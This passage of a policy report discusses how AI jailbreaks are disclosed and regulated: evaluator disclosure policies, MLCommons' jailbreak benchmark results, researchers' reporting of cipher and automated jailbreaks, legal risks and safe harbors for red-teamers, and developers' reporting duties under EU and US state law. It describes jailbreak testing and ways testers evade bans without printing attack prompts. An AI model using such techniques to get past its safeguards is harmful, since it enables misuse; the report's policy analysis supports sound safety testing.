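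Under requirement 5.4, as Transluce describes it, evaluators must publish and follow a responsible disclosure policy for vulnerabilities they find in independent evaluations. Transluce doesn't mention a required deadline, so two evaluators could presumably set very different deadlines and both comply. Developers can still learn from a published policy what to expect, and outsiders can check whether the evaluator followed it.

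The policy has a large exception for binding agreements. Suppose Alder gives Transluce special access to its model under an NDA, and Transluce then finds the pathogen jailbreak. The NDA might prevent Transluce from publishing after 60 days, and Transluce promises only to follow the spirit of its policy within the agreement. Evaluators are also likely to learn the most under such agreements. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) expects them to include NDAs and rules about evaluators' notes, but warns that too much developer control could undermine the evaluator's independence. Transluce could avoid much of the problem by writing the 60-day limit into the agreement before testing starts.

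### The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark

Benchmark publishers have a further reason to keep their test prompts secret. Developers who see the prompts could train their models to refuse them without making the models safer in general, which would make the benchmark useless. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs standard tests of AI systems, faced this problem when it released the first complete results from its jailbreak benchmark in October 2026.

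*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that measures how much less safe a model becomes when users try known jailbreaks. The researchers sent 264 harmful requests, 24 in each of 11 categories, to eight models with open weights, then rewrote the requests using known jailbreaks and sent them again. A group of AI models judged whether the answers were unsafe. Each test was a single text exchange, so the results provide little evidence about long conversations or models that use tools.

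The main measure, the Resilience Gap, is the percentage of safe answers to the plain requests minus the percentage of safe answers to the rewritten ones. Across all the models, 88.92 percent of answers were safe for plain requests and 81.35 percent were safe under attack, a gap of 7.57 percentage points.

The gap was largest for subjects that models normally refuse most reliably. The share of unsafe answers rose from 1.56 to 16.67 percent for violent crime and from 3.65 to 17.85 percent for weapons capable of mass harm. When a model already answers many plain requests in a category, a jailbreak has fewer refusals to overcome.

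The three smallest models had an average gap of about 21 points. Three of the five larger ones, from Google, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than to the plain requests. These models may have recognized the jailbreaks or failed to understand the rewritten requests, or the judges may have missed some unsafe answers. The benchmark can't distinguish between these explanations.

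When Maple and colleagues compared the judges with human labels, the judges passed 16.4 percent of unsafe answers as safe and flagged 37.9 percent of safe answers as unsafe. The second rate can't apply to the benchmark as a whole, because the judges would then have flagged at least 37.9 percent of all answers, and they flagged only 18.65 percent under attack. The human-labeled answers may have been harder to judge than the benchmark's, which probably included many plain refusals. The judges' error rate on the benchmark is therefore unclear, and small differences between models shouldn't count for much.

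These errors also limited what MLCommons published. It names each model and gives its overall grade and Resilience Gap, but reports results for each harm and type of attack only as averages across all models. A customer can learn that a model did badly overall, but not whether it was especially likely to help with weapons. MLCommons decided that results this sensitive need margins of error, which it can't yet calculate properly.

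MLCommons plans to publish each model's results for most categories once it can measure them accurately. For weapons, it doesn't expect ever to publish more than the average across models, because the worst misuse would be catastrophic and depends on specialized knowledge. It gave child sexual exploitation equal scrutiny but reached a different conclusion, because child-safety experts said each model's results would help organizations that respond to abuse. This is a good way to decide because it considers who would use each result instead of assuming that more disturbing subjects need more secrecy.

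MLCommons gave the developers 14 days' notice. When it announced its general benchmarking policy, MLCommons said it wanted to balance giving developers notice and a practice test against testing many systems and keeping the results current. Two weeks is probably too short to fix a serious weakness, but the developers don't get the attack prompts anyway. Maple and colleagues think developers should learn only in general terms how a model fails. This protects the test but gives developers less information than an ordinary vulnerability report. MLCommons could help by retiring a few prompts after each release and sending them to the developers, since even one example can help block similar attacks.

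MLCommons names a model in its results unless the model's license or terms of use prohibit benchmarking, and none of the eight did. The rule may matter more when MLCommons tests closed models, which it plans to do. A company with weak safeguards could presumably keep its name out of the results by changing its terms.

Secrecy also makes the benchmark harder to check. After running the tests, Maple and colleagues discovered that Qwen 2.5 7B, one of the models tested, had helped generate the prompts for one of the attacks. This may have made the model look less resilient than it is, though they calculated that its grade would not change. They disclosed the mistake, but an outsider could hardly have found it, because the attacks are secret. MLCommons keeps the evidence for authorized auditors, but so far it has reported only one review of the attacks, by one of its own member organizations.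 A review from outside MLCommons would be more convincing, especially since some contributors work for companies that develop AI models.

### Two researchers' disclosure statements

Individual researchers usually have no written policy or auditors. They often explain their decisions in a short statement in the paper. Two statements from 2026 show how much those decisions can differ.

In *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning*, Rivasseau (2026) describes reporting a jailbreak to three developers. He emailed Anthropic's user-safety address in April and again on May 20, but got no meaningful reply. He then wrote to Anthropic researchers at addresses he found on their papers, and one promised to pass his detailed report to the right teams. OpenAI replied within days to a report he sent through its content form and said it had forwarded the findings.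 Google never replied to two reports he sent through Gemini on the same day.

This is one person's experience, and OpenAI's polite reply doesn't prove that the company fixed anything. But Google's silence and the need for a personal contact at Anthropic fit what Barton-Cooper and Gleave reported. The cyber program Anthropic opened in July wouldn't have solved the problem, because it covers only Fable 5 and Rivasseau had tested older models.

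Rivasseau wrote that he was temporarily withholding his findings so that the companies could work on a fix. He gave no publication date in that statement, though the paper is now public. A date would have given Anthropic and Google more reason to answer, and OpenAI would have known how long it had before publication.

In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) tested models from the same three companies and notified none of them. He reasoned that the general approaches behind his successful jailbreaks were already well known, so he had no new vulnerability to report. But he withheld the exact prompts because attackers might reuse them, and invited researchers to ask him for copies.

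The two decisions are somewhat inconsistent. If the exact wording could help an attacker even though the approach is familiar, it could also help a developer. An engineer at Google may know a type of jailbreak well without knowing that it works on the company's latest model. Novelty matters for academic credit, but a developer mainly needs to know whether a technique still works. Owiredu-Ashley could have sent each company the results for its own models with very little effort.

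Withholding the prompts also did less to prevent misuse because he released the automated framework that produced them. Someone with enough computing power could probably use it to generate similar prompts. He expects people to use the framework mainly for defense, and it may well help developers test their models. But a researcher who releases such a tool should judge the risk by what the tool can produce, not only by the prompts left out of the paper.

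### When withholding stops helping

Many universal jailbreaks are easy to rediscover, and withholding such a technique does little to stop skilled attackers. It might stop people who would paste in a prompt from a news story but would never spend an evening experimenting. Keeping the exact wording private therefore has some value, but not enough to justify a long delay. If the pathogen jailbreak is easy to find, the researcher should agree only to a short embargo.

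If a model's weights are public, researchers who wait for a complete fix before publishing may wait forever. Transluce is especially willing to withhold dangerous details in such cases, which makes sense if the details would let novices do something they couldn't do before. But a capable attacker can retrain the model to stop refusing and may not need a jailbreak, so withholding details protects people mainly against less skilled attackers.

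The result is still useful to companies that host the open model, which can add a classifier or switch to another model once they know its safeguards are weak. The researcher could publish the model's name and the kind of harm, and send the prompts privately to the largest hosts. She should leave the model's answers about the pathogen out of both the publication and the private messages.

If a developer doesn't answer a report, waiting longer is unlikely to produce a fix. Under Transluce's policy, a developer can't delay publication indefinitely by ignoring the report. Transluce may also give no advance warning to developers that have a record of retaliating against researchers or that lack a reasonable disclosure policy to protect researchers. This gives developers a reason to treat researchers better, but publishing a working attack without warning could harm people who had no say in the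 developer's policy.

The researcher has better ways to respond to Cedar's silence. She can announce that the jailbreak still works, and she can give the details to CERT/CC or a government testing institute, and to companies that have built Cedar's model into their products. Those companies can then add their own safeguards without waiting for Cedar.

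## Legal protection for people who test AI systems

The researcher may have broken Alder's rules by finding the pathogen jailbreak, because she deliberately sent the model dozens of requests that Alder's usage policy forbids. Alder can close her account, and it might also sue her or complain to the police. A safe harbor is a promise or legal rule that protects good-faith testers from some or all of these consequences. In late 2026 no American law gave her a general safe harbor, so she had to rely on prosecutors' restraint and on whatever Alder had promised.

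### What a tester risks

| Risk | How a tester could run into it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Account ban | Her requests set off the developer's monitoring | Documented as a penalty for misuse, but it is unclear how often good-faith testers receive it |
| Contract claim | She breaches the terms of service, for example by collecting answers with a script | The terms exist, but a lawsuit is only feared |
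| Computer-misuse charge | A prosecutor treats her testing as access without authorization | Feared |
| Copyright claim | A developer argues that she got around a technical protection | Feared, but less likely since the US Copyright Office gave its opinion in 2024 |
| Illegal outputs | The model produces images of child sexual abuse | Documented in Britain, where criminal liability kept developers from testing for this |

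A ban is the most likely of these risks. OpenAI had to stop its enforcement system from banning UK AISI's testers, and an independent researcher who behaved the same way would get no such exception. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who demonstrate flaws. A banned researcher can't check whether the developer has fixed the jailbreak, and may lose an account needed for other work.

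Terms of service can also forbid the methods that make a report useful. In *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*, Cohen and Sherrets give bans on "reverse engineering" and "automatic data collection" as examples of terms that can deter researchers. To report that a jailbreak works in 40 of 50 attempts, a researcher would probably script the attempts, which might breach a ban on automatic data collection.

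It is unclear whether any developer has sued a good-faith jailbreaker, or whether any prosecutor has charged one. Even a small chance of legal action can put people off, since few graduate students could risk becoming the test case.

### Computer-misuse law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986 is the main U.S. federal law against hacking. In 2022 the Justice Department told its prosecutors for the first time not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases* defines such research as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw or vulnerability in good faith.

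It is debatable whether a jailbreak is a security flaw in this sense. A prompt injection that makes an AI assistant leak its user's email easily fits the definition, while a test of whether a model gives racist answers does not. The pathogen jailbreak falls between the two because it defeats a safeguard but exposes nobody's data. Developers that exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programs slightly weaken the researcher's position, since a prosecutor could point out that the industry doesn't treat jailbreaks as vulnerabilities.

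HackerOne (2025) told the White House that the policy doesn't explicitly cover tests for toxic content and other harms outside security, which leaves researchers at legal risk. HackerOne has a commercial interest in such testing, but its reading fits the department's definition.

Another part of the 2022 policy may help jailbreakers more. Robertson's *Justice department cfaa hacking law guideline limits security research* reports that prosecutors must also avoid charging people merely for violating a website's terms of service. If the researcher used her own account and did nothing worse than send forbidden requests, this rule should protect her even if a jailbreak isn't a security flaw.

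Her position weakens if Alder tells her to stop. The law firm Foley & Lardner, in *New DOJ CFAA Enforcement Policy Offers Solace*, advised businesses to notify people that their actions are unauthorized, because a cease and desist letter may be enough to meet the burden of proof. A ban notice might have a similar effect, so a researcher who opens a new account after a ban takes a bigger risk than one who was never warned.

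The policy also has limits that apply to all security research. It binds only federal prosecutors, and the department can change it. Defendants can't rely on it in court, and it doesn't stop a company from bringing a civil claim, as Krebs on Security's *What Counts as “Good Faith Security Research?”* (2022) reported.

HackerOne asked the Justice Department in April 2024 to write a charging policy for AI research. That autumn, a senior official said her division was updating a different document, its 2017 guidance for companies that run vulnerability disclosure programs, to cover AI systems (Federal News Network, *DoJ revising vulnerability disclosure framework to encourage AI red teaming*). New guidance might persuade companies to authorize more testing, but it wouldn't change whom prosecutors may charge. HackerOne was still asking for the charging policy a year later.

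Since then, Executive Order 14409 has directed the Attorney General to prioritize enforcing the CFAA and the laws on identity fraud and wire fraud against people who use AI to break into computers or use AI agents to obtain data unlawfully for a criminal purpose. The directive, in Section 4 of the order as printed in the Federal Register, does not mention good-faith research.

Section 4 targets what people do with a model, so most jailbreak testing falls outside it. Suppose two testers jailbreak the same model and get it to write an exploit for a hospital's records software. One runs the exploit on a copy of the software on her own laptop. The other runs it against a hospital's live server, without permission, to prove it works. Only the second has broken into someone else's computer, and the new priority makes prosecution for that more likely. The order doesn't withdraw the 2022 policy,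 but a sentence confirming that the policy still applied would have reassured researchers without weakening enforcement.

### Copyright law

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits getting around technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who runs the Copyright Office. In the round that ended in October 2024, AI researchers asked for an exemption to test models for faults such as biased, sexually explicit or infringing output.

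The Register, Shira Perlmutter, recommended against the exemption, and the Librarian followed her advice. According to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, she concluded that the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control of their own platforms, not from section 1201, and that Congress or another agency might be better placed to help. An exemption from copyright law would not stop Alder from closing an account. HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* adds that the Office found too little evidence that section 1201 had significantly deterred AI testing.

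The refusal helped jailbreakers in one respect. Geiger and Chopra, in the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, explain that the Office found three common techniques do not by themselves violate section 1201: using jailbreak prompts, opening a new account after a ban, and getting around limits on how fast a user can send requests. The Hacking Policy Council, an advocacy group that Geiger represented at the Office's hearing, had asked for this clarification, so the article presents it as a success. The clarification is still valuable because a researcher who receives a legal threat under section 1201 can cite the Office's opinion in reply.

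A court might disagree with the Office, though, and the opinion leaves the legality of other techniques unclear. Someone who broke the encryption on a model stored inside a phone app to test it for racial bias could still be liable. The opinion also doesn't affect the CFAA, a computer-misuse law, so opening a new account after a ban may be risky even if it is safe under copyright law.

For the next round, the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) groups the requests for new or expanded exemptions into ten classes, but it is unclear whether any of them covers AI research. Supporters' evidence was due on December 7, 2026, and opponents have until February 22, 2027. New exemptions would probably not take effect until October 2027. The Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except one for repairing medical devices, so the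 exemption for conventional security research should continue. Given Perlmutter's reasoning, a second request would need evidence that section 1201 itself had prevented some AI research.

### Promises from developers

Developers can protect testers from much of the risk, since they decide whom to ban or sue. Klyman and colleagues called for such protection in June 2024, noting that Congress already encourages companies to protect people who do conventional security research. The 2025 plan for reporting AI flaws, led by Longpre, included a safe harbor for researchers who follow agreed rules.

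HackerOne (2026) turned the idea into standard terms in January. A company that adopts its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor promises to:

- treat good-faith AI research on its systems as authorized
- refrain from legal action over that research
- grant limited exemptions from terms of service that would otherwise restrict it
- support researchers if a third party brings a claim over authorized work.

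The first promise, to authorize testing, also makes criminal prosecution harder. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes access without authorization, and a prosecutor would struggle to show that a tester lacked authorization if the system's owner had publicly given it. This partly makes up for the gap in the Justice Department's policy.

Any company with a program on HackerOne can adopt these terms. HackerOne turns on its older safe harbor for conventional security research by default in new programs, but a company must choose the AI version. After that, only HackerOne's staff can turn off the AI version. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* says that protection should not depend on a researcher accepting particular terms when submitting a report, and that a company can't withdraw it retroactively. The company also can't decide alone that someone acted in bad faith. If the two sides disagree, they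 are supposed to consult common research practice, but HackerOne doesn't provide an arbitrator.

HackerOne named no adopters when it launched the safe harbor. It listed Anthropic among its customers, but a customer can run a program without adopting these terms. According to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, Anthropic's own policy is that good-faith researchers should do only the minimum needed to prove that a vulnerability exists. That condition works well for a leaking database, where one exposed record may be proof enough, but it is harder to apply to a universal jailbreak, because a researcher can't show that a technique works on many harmful requests without making many of them.

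HackerOne's safe harbor terms cover attempts to bypass safety measures, but a company can adopt them without accepting jailbreak reports, because adoption doesn't change what its program includes. A tester who wants to try a product outside the program's scope should therefore ask first.

The terms also apply only to systems that the company owns or controls. If Alder adopts them and the researcher then tries her jailbreak on Birch's and Cedar's models to find out who else needs a warning, Alder cannot authorize those tests. Its support might help if Birch sued her, but HackerOne's announcement doesn't specify whether support means paying for a lawyer or writing a letter. No company can permit her to possess material that the criminal law forbids.

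### What the state bills leave out

State lawmakers could fill some of these gaps, but so far their bills on frontier AI have concentrated on developers' duties. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) reviews ten bills in seven states. Four of the bills are now law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. None of the ten creates an offense or a safe harbor for researchers. Disclose.io, which campaigns for safe harbors, acknowledges that the bills impose nothing on researchers directly.

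The review mainly concerns people who use a frontier model to test other systems, such as a penetration tester who asks it to analyze a scan of a client's network. Disclose.io worries that a legal duty to reduce the risk of cyberattacks will give developers another reason to refuse ambiguous requests. It calls this an inference and notes that developers were already refusing to help with attacks before anyone drafted the bills.

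The inference is plausible even though the bills concern disasters. In California and the states that followed its wording, the threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. No authorized test causes harm near that scale. But a developer can't wait to see how much damage a request causes, so it has to restrict the capability that could cause a disaster, which also restricts ordinary testers.

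A bill's wording can affect whether an approved security test counts as a cyberattack. Michigan's bill refers to a cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by" a model and doesn't distinguish a criminal from a tester with a client's permission. California's covers attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, which excludes most human-led tests but perhaps not an automated scanner that a client has approved. Connecticut's law defines a cyberattack as access without authorization, or beyond what the owner authorized, so an approved test doesn't count. Disclose.io recommends this definition to other states, though the definition doesn't stop a developer from treating an approved test as misuse.

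These laws give even less protection to someone who tests the model itself. Michigan's bill excludes "evaluating the foundation model" from its definition of deploying one, which helps a laboratory test its own product but doesn't give outsiders permission to test it. A state could bar developers from suing researchers who test a model in good faith and report what they find. That rule would also apply to companies that never adopt HackerOne's terms.

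### Britain's authorized testers

Britain has dealt with a narrower problem, in which a successful test can itself be a crime. Creating or possessing images of child sexual abuse is illegal there even if an AI model made them, so a developer risked committing an offense if it succeeded in jailbreaking its image model into producing them. According to DIGIT, developers therefore couldn't run these safety tests, and people could only remove images after someone had created them.

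In November 2025 the UK government announced an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill that would let "authorised testers", including technology companies and child protection charities, test AI models to help prevent child sexual abuse, as CARE's *Government to allow testing of AI systems to prevent child sexual abuse* (2025) reported. The bill became law on April 29, 2026, as the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*.

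The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) describes a "Technology Testing Defence" that lets the Secretary of State permit relevant organizations to possess software made for generating abuse images, for example to find out what it can do. The Act does not itself authorize any organization. It makes such software illegal for anyone without permission, with a maximum sentence of five years, but in late August the official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) still listed that offense as not yet in force. It is unclear whether the Secretary of State has since approved any testers.

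Once it is working, this permission will be stronger than anything a developer can offer, because it will remove criminal liability, but it will help far fewer people. An independent researcher who suspects that a model can produce abuse images will not be able to test it unless her organization has approval. Without approval, she should report her suspicion to someone who has it.

This restriction makes sense because the output is harmful as soon as it exists, and a small number of approved organizations can do the testing. The same restriction would work poorly for jailbreaks in general. Nobody could have approved in advance all the students and hobbyists who have found jailbreaks, and requiring approval for every test would mostly slow down the people who planned to report what they found.

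### Would a safe harbor protect criminals?

One worry about a broader safe harbor is that anyone caught misusing a model could claim to be testing it. Someone who had jailbroken Alder's model to write ransomware might say he was about to report the jailbreak.

The usual conditions deal with most such cases by requiring testers to act in good faith, stay within the program's scope and report promptly. HackerOne's terms exclude research done for extortion, so a person who threatened to publish a jailbreak unless Alder paid him would lose protection. The ransomware writer would be outside any reasonable scope once he ran the ransomware on someone else's computer. Reporting the jailbreak would also let Alder block it, so a criminal who wanted to keep using it would not want to report it.

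Quick reporting is the most useful of the three conditions because it is the easiest to check. Judging someone's motives from a chat log is difficult, but Alder can see when a jailbreak first worked and when the report arrived. A fixed deadline, perhaps a week after the first success, would give an honest tester time to confirm the result. It would also stop someone from using a jailbreak for months and calling it research only after Alder noticed.

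A criminal could still report one jailbreak and keep using another, or sell a technique the day before reporting it. A safe harbor should therefore cover only the testing and leave Alder free to sue over anything else the person did. A promise not to sue is also worth little to criminals, who usually rely on hiding their identity.

Protection against bans is riskier for developers. When Alder's monitoring catches someone extracting instructions for a cyberattack, its staff can't tell right away whether the user is a researcher, and waiting a week to find out could be dangerous. Alder should therefore be free to suspend the account immediately. It could promise to review the case quickly and restore access if the user was testing in good faith and met the conditions.

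None of these conditions would stop a malicious user from saving the answers about pathogens and then promptly reporting the jailbreak. A duty to delete the answers would depend on the user's honesty.

It makes sense to vet people before they test AI systems on the most dangerous subjects, as Anthropic and OpenAI already do in their biology bounties. A safe harbor could protect anyone else who accidentally finds a jailbreak on these subjects, if they stop after the first dangerous answer and report it. They would not have to prove that the jailbreak was universal, because the developer or a government institute could test that.

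## What laws and formal standards require

Testers have few legal protections, and the developer that receives their report has legal duties. Suppose the researcher's jailbreak is universal and works on requests about hacking as well as pathogens. She has told Alder privately, Alder has reproduced it, and nobody knows of any harm. The AI laws of California, New York and Illinois don't require Alder to report the jailbreak to anyone, though the EU's rules might indirectly require it to.

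If criminals had used the jailbreak to attack a hospital's network, and a patient had died because doctors could not see her records, Alder would have five days to report this under the EU's code of practice. It probably still wouldn't have to report it under the state laws, which cover only much larger disasters.

The table assumes that Alder has signed the EU's code, earns more than $500 million a year, and used enough computing power in training for the state laws to apply.

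| Instrument | Report the unused jailbreak? | Fix it? | Let outsiders test? | Report a serious attack? | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code | Perhaps, in an updated risk report | Yes, if the risk is no longer acceptable | Yes, selected evaluators | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | No | From December 2027, if it counts as a vulnerability | No | First warning within 24 hours, if the Act applies | €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
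| California SB 53 | No | Only if Alder's own framework requires it | No | Within 15 days, if it is catastrophic | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | No | Only if Alder's own framework requires it | No | Within 72 hours, if it is catastrophic | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315, from 2027 | No | From 2028, if Alder's own framework requires it | No, but a yearly audit from 2028 | Within 72 hours, if it is catastrophic | $1 million, then $3 million |

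None of these rules requires Alder to publish the working prompt or to warn Birch and Cedar.

### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the risk that the most capable models could cause widespread harm to things such as public health, security or fundamental rights. These developers must assess and reduce such risks, protect the model from theft, and report serious incidents "without undue delay", according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*. The article doesn't specify a number of days. The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) explains in detail how developers can comply.

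Signing the Code is optional, but the Act's duties are binding. Under *Article 55*, a developer that follows neither an approved code nor a European harmonized standard must show the Commission that it complies in some other adequate way. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) lists requests for information, access to models and recalls among the Commission's powers. The Commission can also impose the fines in the table under Article 101.

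The Code requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)". One successful jailbreak doesn't prove that Alder has broken this rule, since expert testers have found universal jailbreaks even in heavily protected models. Alder would find it much harder to defend leaving a reported jailbreak unfixed for months.

Alder also has a more specific duty to reconsider its model's risks. When it released the model, it had to give the Commission's AI Office, which oversees these developers, a report explaining why the risks were acceptable. The explanation must include a safety margin that allows for people getting around the safeguards, and the report must list foreseeable conditions that would invalidate the explanation. If the jailbreak materially undermines the explanation, Alder must repeat its full risk assessment and update the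 report. If it then finds the risks unacceptable, it must strengthen the safeguards, and restrict or withdraw the model if necessary.

This could amount to a duty to report an unused jailbreak, but it leaves Alder a lot of discretion. Alder judges whether its explanation still holds. It has a "reasonable amount of time" to finish an update, then five business days to share it with the AI Office. One possible reason for an update is a near miss, which the Code defines as "a situation in which a serious incident could have, but ultimately did not, materialise". Alder could argue that a researcher who was only testing the model never came close to causing an incident, or that its safety margin already allowed for an occasional jailbreak.

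The AI Office would probably hear something eventually, because developers normally have to update the report on their most capable models every six months, and the report has to describe the limitations of their safeguards. A near miss on a similar model can also be a reason for an update. If Cedar had signed the Code and learned that the jailbreak worked on Alder's model, it might have to reconsider the report on its own model.

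The Code has stricter rules on outside testing. Alder must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable released model and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as about as safe as a suitable reference model, or safer. It must publish its criteria for choosing the evaluators. It may not take legal or technical action against them for testing the model or publishing their findings, as long as they meet conditions such as not knowingly creating a significant risk to public safety and not using their findings to make threats.

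Evaluators must also follow Alder's disclosure procedure, but that procedure can't let Alder block publication for more than 30 business days (about six weeks) after Alder learns of the findings. This is close to CERT/CC's usual 45 days, whereas Anthropic's and OpenAI's biology bounties require indefinite silence. Alder could insist on a longer delay in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the systemic risk. Publishing a working pathogen jailbreak would probably qualify, but reporting that Alder had taken four months to fix one probably wouldn't.

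It is unclear how much this would help the researcher. The protection is for evaluators with no financial or operational dependence on the developer, and Alder chooses whom to admit. If she found the jailbreak as an ordinary user, or signed an NDA to join a bounty, she might not be covered. The Code mentions bug bounties and anonymous reporting channels only as examples of how a developer could monitor its model after release, so Alder doesn't have to offer either.

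After an attack, the Code sets precise deadlines for a first report to the AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights.

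The hospital attack is a serious breach, so Alder would have five days to report it, or two if the damage to the hospital's operations was irreversible. The deadline is counted from when Alder becomes aware of its model's involvement, and a reasonable suspicion is enough to require a report. Because a developer that never looked for misuse could remain unaware of it for a long time, the Code also requires developers to review sources such as police reports, news coverage, research papers and incident databases.

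The first report covers the harm, the events that led to it, and Alder's response. Alder can supply the attackers' inputs, and its analysis of how they got past the safeguards, in later reports. These are due at least every four weeks until Alder resolves the incident, and a final report is due within 60 days after that. This order makes sense because officials can respond to an attack before they have the exact prompt. The Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025, according to MLex (2025).

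### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers software and hardware products, including the remote computing they need to work. Since September 11, 2026, Article 14 has required manufacturers to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send a first warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix becomes available. The reports go to a national cybersecurity team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Manufacturers must also tell affected users.

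A jailbreak that nobody has exploited doesn't trigger this duty. The hospital attack might not trigger it either, because the Act generally doesn't cover a service that people use only through a website. Whether it applies could depend largely on whether the criminals used Alder's website or an app that relies on the same model.

Whether a jailbreak is a vulnerability in the Act's sense is also debatable. Active exploitation means that a malicious actor has used a vulnerability in a system without the owner's permission. Alder could argue that the criminals broke into the hospital's system, while its own model kept working normally. A regulator could reply that the criminals got past the safeguards on Alder's system without Alder's permission. A prompt injection that made Alder's assistant leak a customer's files would fit the Act much better.

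The Act's other duties apply from December 11, 2027. Manufacturers will then need a coordinated disclosure policy, and will have to fix vulnerabilities without delay and publish information about the ones they have fixed. If regulators treated jailbreaks as vulnerabilities, these duties would go further than the AI Act's code on both repair and publication. Commission guidance could settle whether jailbreaks count as vulnerabilities before the duties apply.

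### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. McDonald Hopkins' *Big tech, meet big oversight* gives the same date for Illinois' SB 315. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes all three as using the same core template, and they define a reportable event almost identically.

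In the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a "critical safety incident" is any of the following:

- Someone accesses, changes or steals the model's weights, and this causes death or injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" materializes and causes harm.
- Loss of control of the model causes death or injury.
- The model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

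An unused jailbreak fits none of these. A developer must report deception by the model even before it harms anyone, but in a jailbreak a user manipulates the model, and the developer isn't necessarily deceived. Lawmakers therefore accepted that some dangers justify a report before any harm occurs, but didn't include jailbreaks among them. SB 53 was already in force when Amazon's researchers found their jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, but on the public evidence it didn't require Anthropic to report the finding.

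The hospital attack probably isn't reportable either. A catastrophic risk means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have done one of certain things, such as giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon or carrying out a cyberattack "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". A hospital attack that killed 60 patients would meet this second requirement if the criminals left Alder's model to carry it out alone, but not if they directed the attack themselves and used the model for advice. A biological attack that seriously injured 60 people would also qualify if the model had given expert-level help with the weapon, even if people closely supervised the model.

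The three laws exclude risks from information that is already public in a substantially similar form, much as the draft severity scales give no points for help that attackers could get elsewhere. But the information has to be available from a source other than a foundation model, the laws' term for a general-purpose AI model. Alder couldn't rely on this exclusion just because Birch's model would give the same answer. This condition avoids a weakness of the severity scales, under which one developer's poor safeguards can make another's jailbreak look less serious.

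If the attack does qualify, Alder must report it to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which contains the current text of the RAISE Act, allows 72 hours after Alder determines, or has enough information to reasonably believe, that an incident has happened. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also allows 72 hours from reasonable belief, and requires a report to both the attorney general and the state's emergency agency. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, Alder must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours in all three states.

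The fines are small for companies of this size. Even for a developer just over the $500 million revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. Smaller developers of frontier models also have to report incidents, but the fines for not reporting apply only to large ones.

### What the state laws require besides incident reports

A large developer must publish and follow a framework that describes how it reduces catastrophic risks and uses third parties to check its safeguards. This is the closest the state laws come to requiring Alder to fix a jailbreak. If Alder's framework promises to block every confirmed universal jailbreak within two weeks, leaving one open for three months could lead to a fine. A violation would be hard to prove if the framework promises only to "respond appropriately". The laws therefore give developers a reason to be vague, although New York requires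 them to describe their approach "in detail".

The ban on false or misleading statements could be more useful. Suppose Alder announces that no known jailbreak can get pathogen instructions from its model, when its staff have just reproduced the researcher's jailbreak. That could be a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk, and the exception for reasonable statements made in good faith probably wouldn't protect Alder. The company could still say nothing about the jailbreak, but it couldn't safely rely on the researcher's silence to advertise its safeguards.

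When it releases a new model, every frontier developer must also publish a way for people to contact it. The laws don't require anyone to answer, so an inbox that sends an automated reply, like the one Barton-Cooper received from xAI, could be enough to comply.

California and Illinois protect some of Alder's employees if they report dangers to the authorities. An employee who manages the risk of critical safety incidents could tell the attorney general about the unfixed jailbreak if they reasonably believed it created a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Alder couldn't prevent this by contract. The outside researcher who found the jailbreak isn't an employee, so these provisions wouldn't release her from her NDA. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* notes that New York's law leaves out whistleblower protection and third-party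 audits.

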